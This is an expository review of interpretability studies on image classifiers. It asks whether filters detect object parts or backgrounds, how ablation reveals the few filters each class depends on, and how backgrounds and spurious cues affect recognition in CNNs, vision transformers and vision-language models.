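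Errors by crowd workers are a much bigger problem with a random sample of images than with top images. If a concept appears in 1% of images and workers are wrong 13% of the time, they give about 15 false "yes" answers for each correct one. The researchers combined two ratings per image with the automatic estimate, which lowered the cost by a further factor of five. They put the total cost at $720 instead of $108,000.

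Descriptions from five automatic methods correlated only weakly with the activations of 100 units in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. At 0.19, a description accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors may explain some of this weakness. The best method, Linear Explanations, was also the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations.

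In a separate automatic comparison, Network Dissection's labels had a correlation of 0.12 for the ResNet-50 and 0.03 for the transformer, while the best single-concept method reached 0.24 and 0.30. Oikarinen and colleagues think the main reason is that Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, which matter in the late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. They expect Network Dissection's labels to do better on scene-trained networks and on lower layers. Network Dissection also needs feature maps, which made it a poor fit for the transformer.

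### Labels written by language models

Newer methods let a language model propose descriptions, so they don't depend on a fixed list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names, five of which activate the unit strongly. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then proposes a more general concept that summarises the best ones. For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting".

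A concept proposed by the language model was a better label than any of the starting names for 25% of units on average. A fixed list therefore misses better labels for these units, even when it consists of the classes the network learned.

How good the labels look depends heavily on the test. The *CoSy* benchmark (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares a unit's activation on generated pictures of the concept with its activation on other images. LINE's average score on it was 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the next best method scored 0.84. But when Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the correlation between activation and an automatic estimate of how well each real image fitted the label, LINE averaged only 0.047, though this was still the highest of the four methods they compared.

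The two results are compatible because pictures of weightlifting can reliably activate a unit more than ordinary pictures do, even if most of the variation in its activation on ordinary pictures has other causes. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the benchmark's measures fail some recent sanity checks for such tests. LINE also uses the same image generator as the benchmark. Its benchmark scores fell with a different generator but stayed above those of the other methods.

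Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that the search may follow only one of the concepts that a polysemantic unit responds to. LINE always returns its highest-scoring concept, whereas the annotators could answer "no". Calculating the share of units with a concept from LINE's labels would therefore still require choosing a measure and a cut-off.

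## Are the filters that recognition depends on the part filters?

The counts so far give every filter equal weight. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measured how much each fifth-layer filter of their AlexNet contributes to recognising each object class. For an average class, about nine of the 256 filters clearly mattered. The annotators had labelled 40% of these as part filters, compared with 7% of all filters. Part filters are far more common among the filters that recognition depends on most, but they are still a minority of them.

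### What the network loses without a filter

The researchers ran the network on every image of a class and recorded its score for that class. Then they set one filter's feature map to zero and recorded the scores again. They call the average fall in the score the filter's discriminativeness for the class:

δⱼ = (1 / |I|) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ)

Here, I is the set of images of the class, sᵢ is the score for image i with the whole network, and sᵢʲ is the score without filter j. If the average score for cars falls from 70 to 64 without a filter, the filter's δ for cars is 6. A negative δ means the average score rises without the filter.

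A filter counts as discriminative if its δ is greater than 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of δ over the layer's 256 filters. Seven filters passed this test for cars, and 105 different filters passed it for at least one of the 16 classes.

The cut-off partly determines how many filters pass. If the values of δ were pure noise, spread around zero in a bell curve, about six of the 256 would still exceed 2σ. An average of nine is therefore weak evidence that recognition depends on only a few filters. Removing whole sets of filters gives much better evidence:

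| Filters set to zero | Filters removed | Fall in mean score | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 69.2 |
| All discriminative filters | about 9 | 48.6 | 20.6 |
| All other filters | about 247 | 28.8 | 40.4 |

Removing the nine discriminative filters lowers the score by 5.4 points per filter, while removing the rest lowers it by 0.12 points per filter, a ratio of about 46. The other filters still matter, since the score falls by two fifths without them. The two drops add up to 77.4 points, more than the original score. If the score can't go below zero, the contributions of the two sets must overlap, so some of what the nine filters add depends on the others.

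Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that each class has a few specialised filters and that classes share few of them. Nine filters for each of 16 classes make 144 filter-class pairs, so each of the 105 filters is discriminative for 1.4 classes on average. Picking nine filters at random for each class would give about 112 different filters. The classes therefore share their important filters about as much as they would by chance, which is weak support for specialisation.

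### What the important filters respond to

The researchers looked up the annotators' labels for the discriminative filters. The last two columns below follow from their percentages.

| Label | All filters | Discriminative filters | Ratio | Filters with this label that are discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | 7% | 40% | 5.7 | 20% |
| Something else | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 11% |
| Background | 3% | 4% | 1.3 | 5% |
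| No consistent concept | 78% | 18% | 0.2 | 1% |

An average class has nine discriminative filters. About four respond to a part, three to something else and fewer than two to nothing consistent. The missing 8% are probably "not sure" answers. Over all classes, the 40% that respond to a part come to about 58 of the 144 pairs, while a rate of 7% would give ten. That difference is too large to be due to chance in a small sample.

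The last column shows that four out of five part filters are not discriminative. The network may rely on them very little, or they may duplicate each other. If five filters all respond to cats' heads, removing any one may barely affect recognition.

Part of the increase from 7% to 40% comes from filters that are hardly active on a class. They rarely show a consistent concept there, and zeroing them changes almost nothing, so they lower the share of part filters in the whole layer but hardly appear among the discriminative ones. In a fairer comparison that leaves out filters without a concept, parts make up 35% of the remaining filters in the layer and 54% of the remaining discriminative ones, a ratio of only 1.5. The network does seem to rely more on part filters than on other filters that have a concept, but the preference is much weaker than the original ratio of 5.7 suggests.

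### How the overlap could mislead

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have overestimated the number of part filters because the important filters are so often part filters. Among filters that strongly affect a class, four in ten respond to parts, and most of another three in ten respond to pieces or combinations of parts. A person who looks only at these filters could easily conclude that the layer consists mainly of part detectors.

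This explanation fits Simonyan and colleagues' maps of important pixels well. A filter affects such a map only as far as it affects the class score, so a few discriminative filters could account for most of the map. The explanation fits Zeiler and Fergus's results less well, because they displayed a random selection of filters.

### Patches with and without names

Most of the discriminative filters classed as "something else" responded to a piece of a part or a combination of parts, rather than to a colour or texture. Bicycle wheels are usually large in the photographs, and some important filters responded to only one region of the wheel, such as the bottom. For birds, one of the five most discriminative filters responded to the wing and tail together. Others responded to a part and the area next to it.

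The locations also varied by class. The top filters for cats were mostly active on the head, and those for horses on the body and legs. Those for cars were active all over the bodywork. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used hand-designed descriptions of edges instead of a neural network, also found the head most useful for recognising cats and dogs. This suggests that the focus on the head comes at least partly from the photographs.

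These examples fit the view that a network learns patches that recur across images and help to identify the class, and that people happen to have names for some of these patches. On this view, a filter for the bottom of a wheel is the same kind of filter as one for the whole wheel, and filters for unnamed pieces should be discriminative about as often as filters for named parts.

The published percentages allow a rough check. Suppose half of an average class's 26 "something else" filters, or 13, respond to pieces or combinations of parts. Of the 2.7 discriminative filters in this group, between half and all respond to such patches. Between 10% and 21% of the filters for pieces and combinations would then be discriminative, compared with 20% of the part filters. Filters for named parts may be about as likely to be discriminative as filters for pieces and combinations, or up to twice as likely.

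These views would be hard to separate even with better data. People tend to name regions that have a clear shape and look similar from one object to the next, and the same properties make a region useful to a classifier. So a network that does not represent parts as such could still end up with many part filters. The filters with no consistent concept are easier to explain on the patch view, because a pattern can be useful even if an annotator cannot recognise it.

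### Blacking out the parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the importance of parts directly, by covering one part at a time in the photographs, using the outlines from PASCAL-Part, and measuring how far the class score fell. The formula is the same as for filters, except that sᵢʲ is the score with part j covered and the average includes only images that contain that part.

The most important parts differed even between similar classes. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. The wheel was the only part that mattered much for bicycles. The torso was important for horses and cows but less so for cats and dogs. The researchers suggest this is because pets often appear in close-ups that hide the body, and because dogs' torsos vary more between breeds than horses' do. The parts that mattered most were also the ones where the most discriminative filters were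 active, such as the wheels of bicycles and the heads of cats.

Across the 105 parts, a part's importance correlated at 0.65 with the AP of its best set of filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this as quantitative support for the common assumption that networks learn the parts that help recognition. But importance correlated more strongly, at 0.87, with the part's size relative to the object, which alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in importance.

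#### What size alone would explain

Large parts also have higher AP, with a correlation of 0.7. If size were the only connection between importance and AP, the expected correlation between them would be the product of the other two:

0.87 × 0.70 = 0.61

The actual figure is 0.65. The partial correlation, which measures what remains after allowing for size, is

(0.65 − 0.61) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.12

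Because 0.7 is rounded, the correlation of 0.12 could really be anywhere from about zero to 0.23. With only 105 parts, a correlation of 0.12 could also easily arise by chance. The calculation assumes that the relationships are linear and that size is measured the same way throughout. It suggests that the correlation of 0.65 is weak evidence on whether networks favour useful parts over useless parts of the same size. Individual cases, such as the bicycle wheel, are better evidence.

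Covering a larger part would lower the score more both because it removes more evidence about the object and because the covered area itself can confuse the network. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how strong the second effect can be in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and gave the images to a ResNet-50. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the subject. The network increasingly classified the images as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton".

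A covered part is usually one connected region, which should confuse a classifier less than scattered squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that removing random small patches harmed a ResNet-50's accuracy more than removing the most relevant regions first, apparently because scattered patches look like a crossword. Grey also did less harm than black. This helps the part test, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues subtracted the average image before setting the pixels to zero, which in effect replaced each part with the average colour rather than black. They argue that the filters then give no output in the covered region. However, the filters add a constant to their sums, so their output there may not be zero, and the edge of the region can activate filters that detect edges.

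The test may also err in the opposite direction and understate the importance of parts with a distinctive shape because, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge, the boundary of a covered part stays visible. A grey disc where a bicycle's wheel should be still suggests a wheel. Balasubramanian and Feizi confirmed that the shape of a mask can reveal the class.

Covering a random area of the same size elsewhere on the object would have helped separate a part's importance from the effect of its area, but the researchers report no such comparison. Better masking would also help. Balasubramanian and Feizi apply the mask at every layer and fill in a narrow border from neighbouring values, so the network processes only the visible area. With this method, a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy on ImageNet above 70% with up to half of the image removed. But masking remains a problem. *Missingness Bias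 Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier whose predictions shift towards "healthy" when irrelevant regions are covered, even though the tumour remains visible.

### Other networks also depend on a few units per class

Bau and colleagues found a similar concentration in their scene-trained VGG16. They tested how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. To avoid choosing units that looked important by chance, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer on the training images, then used different images to measure the effect of removing units.

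| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes gave similar results. Without a class's 20 most important units, average accuracy fell to 53.0%, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Twenty units are 4% of the layer, about the same proportion as nine of AlexNet's 256 filters.

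The remaining filters seem to matter more in AlexNet, where removing them lowered the score by two fifths. The difference may be due to the measures used, because a class score can fall considerably before the network's answer changes, and Bau and colleagues counted only changed answers.

The results support the claim that each class depends on a few units, but they don't support the claim that these units respond to parts. The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues also found that units among the top four for many classes matched concepts better than units important for one class or none. This agrees with the finding that only a small share of discriminative AlexNet filters had no consistent concept.

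*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a deeper network, ResNet-50. It estimated how much each unit raised or lowered the score of the network's top class. These contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activations. Removing 2% of the units, chosen for their contributions to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Choosing units by their activations worked less well. A highly active unit may have little effect on the top class's score, or may even lower it, so strong activation on a part is a poor guide to a unit's importance.

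### The dispute over selective units

Another study seemed to show that units with a clear preference are no more important than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

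The researchers then removed units one at a time and measured the effect on the network's overall error. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that trying to understand networks by studying such units may be misleading.

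Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed about overall accuracy but also measured the loss of accuracy in each class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

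For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Part of this could be chance, because the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will often be substantial when each class has only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared single units with random mixtures of units. Removing a mixture did less damage to its worst-affected class, so the effect is not just noise. They also removed several units one after another, each time picking the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

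Selectivity was a good guide to damage in the worst-affected class, though a poor guide to overall damage. Matching a concept in Network Dissection was also related to damage in that class, but less strongly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict, from a unit's concept matches, which class the unit mattered to most. When tested on units from two other copies, it picked the right class out of 365 for 39% of them.

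One of their examples is a part filter, a unit that responded to wheels in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Removing it did the most damage to three classes in which wheels are an important part. Another unit in that network responded to lettering on a white background, and removing it hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Lettering is not a part of these objects in the usual sense, but it helps identify them, as the patch view would predict.

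Both studies can be right, because they measure importance for different things. The discriminative filters in the 2016 count affect individual classes, so the findings of Morcos and colleagues do not contradict that count. Morcos and colleagues also note that they did not test selectivity for features, which can differ from selectivity for classes. A wheel filter that responds equally to four of 16 classes (cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes) and to nothing else has a class selectivity of 0.67. A filter that responds only to cars would score 1, though it might not respond to any particular part.

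The networks also differed, because Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks and AlexNet does not use it. Both groups found that batch normalisation makes individual units less specific to a class, so AlexNet could rely more heavily on a few filters per class than many later networks do.

#### Does a network need such units?

Removing a unit from a trained network shows how much that network depends on it, but a network trained differently might not need such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. Penalising it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on a reduced version of ImageNet by more than two percentage points. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5,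 and lost about 2% when it was close to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered the accuracy of every network they tested.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, 2023) reports that class-selective units appear in the first few passes through the training data and then become less common. Suppressing them early in training harmed the network, but suppressing them later had little effect on its final accuracy. Some of the selective units in a trained network may therefore be left over from an early stage. Neither study tested part filters, so networks may need those more than they need class-selective units.

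### From a response to a role

Whether a filter responds to wheels and whether the network needs it to recognise bicycles are separate questions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that even evidence for both does not establish what the filter does. They distinguish between information that is present in a network, information the network uses, and the specific job a component performs. Ablation can show that a component affects the result, but several accounts of its job may predict the same effect.

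The measured effect of removing a filter also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. Hu and colleagues point out that in language models, later components can partly compensate for a removed one. If the same happens in an image classifier, a small fall in the score may understate the filter's normal contribution. The effect also depends on the value that replaces the filter's output. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

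A filter labelled "wheel" might detect wheels or just dark curves near the ground, and removing it would lower the bicycle score in either case.

Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions on which the rival accounts differ. If the filter detects wheels, removing it should lower the score for bicycles with visible wheels and make little difference when something hides the wheels. Removing it should also lower the score for a bicycle hanging on a wall, where no wheel touches the ground. Once the filter is removed, covering the wheels should lower the score less than before. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed filters and covered parts in separate experiments, so their results can't show whether wheels raise the bicycle score through the wheel filters.

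## Which filters follow the background, and does the network rely on them?

In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and cars on roads, so training can favour filters for grass and road. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that such cues improve a network's performance as long as they also hold in new images.

Suppose that 80% of cow photographs show grass, compared with 10% of other photographs. Seeing grass then multiplies the odds of a cow by eight. If the cow is small and blurred, the network might give "cow" a probability of only 5% from the animal alone. The grass raises this to 30%. The training loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it falls from 3.0 to 1.2. If the cow is clear and the network is already 99% sure, the grass lowers the loss only from 0.010 to 0.001. Training therefore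 rewards a grass filter mostly for photographs in which the object is hard to see. (The calculation treats the grass and the animal as independent evidence.)

A filter that responds to the background can mislead the network when an object appears against a different one. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) cites a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training images were on green pastures, and it failed to recognise cows on sandy beaches.

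### Core and spurious features

Singla and Feizi call a visual feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid". A spurious feature can still be useful evidence. A flame is spurious for "matchstick", but when it is bright enough to hide the match, it is the best sign that a match is there.

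To find out which kind of feature a network uses, they examined a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to make it fail. Units in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. Just before the class scores, this network has 2,048 values, each of which is the average of one unit's feature map. The importance of unit *j* for class *i* is

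importance = r̄ⱼ × wᵢⱼ

r̄ⱼ is the unit's average value over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the unit to the class score. The score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 values plus a constant, so the importance is how far the average score would fall without the unit. The ablation test on AlexNet measures much the same thing.

For each class, the researchers took the five most important units and asked five crowd workers whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For each unit, the workers saw the five images of the class that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted, and versions of those images that a program had altered to activate the unit more strongly. A unit counted as spurious for that class if at least three workers chose either a separate object or the background.

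The first study covered 232 classes, including the easiest and hardest for several networks. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000.

| | First study | All ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of a class and a unit | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core pairs | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 (14%) | 630 (13%) |
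| Classes with at least one spurious unit | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with only spurious units | 3 | 15 |

The spurious units are concentrated in certain classes. If the 630 pairs were spread at random, about 490 classes would have at least one, and almost certainly no class would have five. In the first study, the three classes with only spurious units were "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", which people rarely photograph alone.

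Five images are few to judge a unit by, so Singla and colleagues checked whether each unit responded to the same thing in more images. They took the 260 training images of the class that activated the unit most, about a fifth of the class's training images, and showed workers a sample of 15. Most workers saw the same thing throughout the sample for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious pairs. Counting only the pairs that passed, 11% are spurious instead of 13%. The check covers only consistency, so it would not reveal a unit that workers had put in the wrong category.

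### How the count compares with the 3% for AlexNet

The 13% for ImageNet is much higher than the share of AlexNet filters that responded to background on object crops, which was 3% of all filters and 4% of the discriminative ones. All three figures count pairs of a class and a filter and rely on people looking at the strongest activations. But they differ in other ways, most of which raise the ImageNet figure.

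The biggest difference is that workers could choose "separate object", and the published totals combine this answer with "background". The fingers on a band aid and the keys around a space bar are therefore counted together with the grass under a cow. Neither study reports how many of the 630 pairs are background in the narrower sense. The workers also saw whole images instead of crops, and they had no option for a unit without a consistent concept. Excluding filters without a consistent concept from AlexNet's discriminative filters would raise the background share from 4% to about 5%.

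The ImageNet count also covers only five of 2,048 units per class, so it doesn't measure the share of background units in the whole layer. In the first study, spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three. Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search may need to cover more than five units per class, and the share of spurious units might rise if it did.

The remaining 87% is "core", which covers anything on the main object, including whole objects, named parts, sub-part patches and fur. It is therefore not the share of part filters either.

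### One unit, two roles

Singla and colleagues found a unit that seems to respond to mountains. It is spurious for the classes "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", because a mountain is not part of the animal or the ski, but core for "volcano", "valley" and a class of mountains. The unit responds to the same shapes in all six classes, so whether it is core or spurious depends on the photograph's label.

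Whether a filter counts as background therefore depends on the class, so a layer has no fixed share of background filters. The same is true of the AlexNet labels, although a grass filter looks like a pure background filter there because none of the 16 classes was a lawn or a field.

Some units may have two roles because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two different things. The mountain unit isn't an example of this. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, note that 1,000 classes have to share 2,048 units, and that some units are core for one class and spurious for another even though the images look quite different.

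### What happens when noise covers the background

Singla and Feizi tested whether networks use the spurious regions by adding random noise to them. The noise was strongest where the unit was most active and left the image recognisable to a person. A ResNet-50 without adversarial training recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy on drakes by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for noise on a core region, such as the bird's head.

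The drake is an extreme case. Of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, 34 had at least one spurious region where noise did at least 20 points more damage than on some core region. That count is generous because it can compare a class's most influential spurious region with its least influential core region. Water also covers more of the picture than a head, so it receives more noise, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they repeated the test with similar total amounts of noise.

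Singla and colleagues then compared 42 networks. For each network, they subtracted the accuracy with noise on the core regions from the accuracy with noise outside them, then divided the result by the largest difference possible for a network with the same general resistance to noise. A score of 1 means the network depends on the core regions as much as it could, and 0 means noise in either place lowers accuracy equally. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and vision transformers 0.23.

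Adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The count of 630 pairs came from an adversarially trained network, so an ordinary ResNet-50 might have fewer spurious units among its five most important ones.

A network can learn to rely less on the background without losing accuracy. When Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with noise outside the core regions and penalized its sensitivity to the noisy areas, its accuracy rose from 52% to 64% on images with such noise and from 74.4% to 75.0% on unaltered images.

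### What happens when the background changes

Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, so random guessing gives 11% accuracy. The table shows their results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the nine classes.

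| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The fall from 96.2% to 76.3% overstates how much the first network relies on the background, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that can also cause errors. Objects pasted onto another background from their own class have the same edges, so the difference between the second and third rows is a fairer measure. That difference is 6 points for the first network and 14 for the second. Across all the networks in the study, it was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Pasting still affects newer networks. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), three vision transformers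 trained on captioned images lost 6 to 7 points when objects were pasted onto another background from their own class.

It is unclear why ImageNet training reduces the reliance on backgrounds. Having to tell apart 116 kinds of dog may force a network to rely on the dog itself, but when Xiao and colleagues split broad classes into narrower ones, the difference shrank by only 2.3 points. Adding more training images had no noticeable effect.

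In the same study, the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a network choose the background's class. However, even the most misleading insect background fooled the network on only about half of the other objects. The researchers also estimate that a network needs the background to recognise about 35% of images. It recognised these images in their original form but not after they pasted the object onto a random background, so the pasting itself may have caused some of the failures.

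More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they were also more robust to misleading backgrounds. So a network can learn to use the background without depending on it more.

### Which objects need their background?

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers with eight kinds of object on eight kinds of background. The table shows how many percentage points the background changed the accuracy of 20 of these classifiers, compared with the same objects on plain grey.

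| Object | Clouds | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4 | −6 | −44 | −37 | −51 |
| Cat | −8 | −6 | −24 | −24 | −14 |
| Truck | −1 | −1 | −19 | −21 | −7 |
| Horse | −3 | −4 | −9 | −9 | −14 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The results for aeroplanes are what one would expect if the classifiers had learned to associate aeroplanes with the sky. Horses don't fit this explanation so well, since they often stand on grass but were harder to recognise there than against the sky. Grass may make the outline of an object harder to see. The results for dogs may have more to do with ImageNet than with backgrounds. Li added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each kind of object, and so many of those classes are dogs that "dog" may be the classifiers' usual answer when unsure.

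Li used these 20 classifiers to find the hardest way of giving each kind of object a different background, then tested it on the other 20 with new photographs. The 14 that pasting alone hardly affected averaged 43.7% accuracy, compared with 50.3% when objects and backgrounds were paired at random. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused the largest losses. Without aeroplanes, trucks and those two backgrounds, the difference was only about 3 percentage points. Weaker classifiers generally lost more accuracy than stronger ones, a trend Xiao and colleagues had also found six years earlier.

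The size of the object matters too. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, pasted objects at three sizes onto either their own background, with the original object painted out, or a random one. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with the object in the centre:

| Object's share of the image | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% |
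| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% |

With a random background, the network kept 71% of its accuracy for the largest objects but only 23% for the smallest. A vision transformer showed the same pattern. This agrees with the calculation for the blurred cow, in which the grass mattered most when there was little evidence from the animal. However, some of the correct answers on the original background may come from the background alone. The objects were also pasted in as rectangles rather than cut out along their outlines, so they included a little of the original background.

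The AlexNet count used tight crops, where a filter for grass could add little information, even if the network depends on it to find a distant cow. The small share of background filters among the discriminative ones may therefore understate their role in ordinary photographs.

### Models that combine images and language

Recent models that answer questions about pictures also depend on an object's surroundings. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked five such models whether a photograph contained a given object. They used a language model to suggest things that often appear with each object, such as a street for a fire hydrant. They then compared photographs with and without each of these cues.

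The newest model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026. On a collection of everyday scenes, it recognised objects in 96.9% of photographs with the cue and 86.4% of those without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without. The other four models showed the same two effects. Telling three of them which cues might be misleading did not solve the problem.

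The researchers reported only the most influential cue for each object, so these differences are larger than those for a typical cue. The photographs also differ in other ways. For instance, a fire hydrant in a warehouse may be partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle. But the language side of the model doesn't explain the whole effect, because a simple classifier trained on the output of a model's image encoder, the part that processes the picture, showed a similar difference of about 6 points on another collection. In *ORIC* (2025), 18 models of this type also had trouble with objects that didn't suit the scene, such as a large vehicle on a baseball field.

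A strong image classifier may need the background very little and still make mistakes when the background is misleading. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, had an accuracy of 97.5% on the original images and 97.1% without any background. Changing the background's texture lowered its accuracy to 90.1%.

### Backgrounds that are enough on their own

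Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it makes the network choose the class even when the object is absent. Hummingbird feeders are one example. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and another 15% show part of one. Four networks classified photographs of a feeder without a bird as "hummingbird", even when there were bees on it and "bee" was one of the possible answers. In the same way, graffiti led to "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves to "koala".

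The researchers searched for such features in combinations of units instead of single ones. For each class, they multiplied the 2,048 values of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by their weights for that class. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most between images of the class. Two people checked the ten most promising combinations per class and agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes. This is about half of the 630 spurious pairs that Singla and colleagues found, but the criteria were stricter. The search also found features that were not visible in single units, such as the feeder for "hummingbird", which did not show up in any of the five most important units for that class in the earlier study.

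To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, all showing the feature without the object. They measured how often a network gave the class a higher probability for a photograph of the object than for a photograph of the feature alone. A perfect network would score 100%, and guessing would score 50%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 63%. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, scored 80% when trained on the usual 1,000 classes and 91% when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the misleading features, such as bird feeders, are classes of their own in the larger version. These scores are lower than they would be for typical photographs of the features, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified.

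They also removed the harmful combinations from the calculation wherever these raised the class score. The ResNet-50's score on the test rose from 63% to 76%, which is direct evidence that the combinations had caused some of the errors. It doesn't show that removing single background filters would have the same effect, since each combination can draw on many units. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where cropping often removes the object from the photograph and leaves only the background.

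## Why do most filters match no single concept, and do learned directions do better?

Part of the 78% comes from looking at one class at a time, but some filters remain unexplained even when people see images of all kinds. In the scene-trained AlexNet, 62 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (24%) had no valid description. Many researchers now look for concepts in combinations of filters, which match concepts better than single filters do, although nobody seems to have used combinations to count parts and background.

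### What the unnamed filters might be doing

There are four main explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The filter is noise or duplicates other filters | Removing it changes little |
| It detects a pattern that people have no word for | Its strongest images look alike, though nobody can name what they share |
| It is polysemantic | Its strongest images fall into unrelated groups |
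| The concept is spread over many filters | A combination of filters tracks the concept much better than any one of them |

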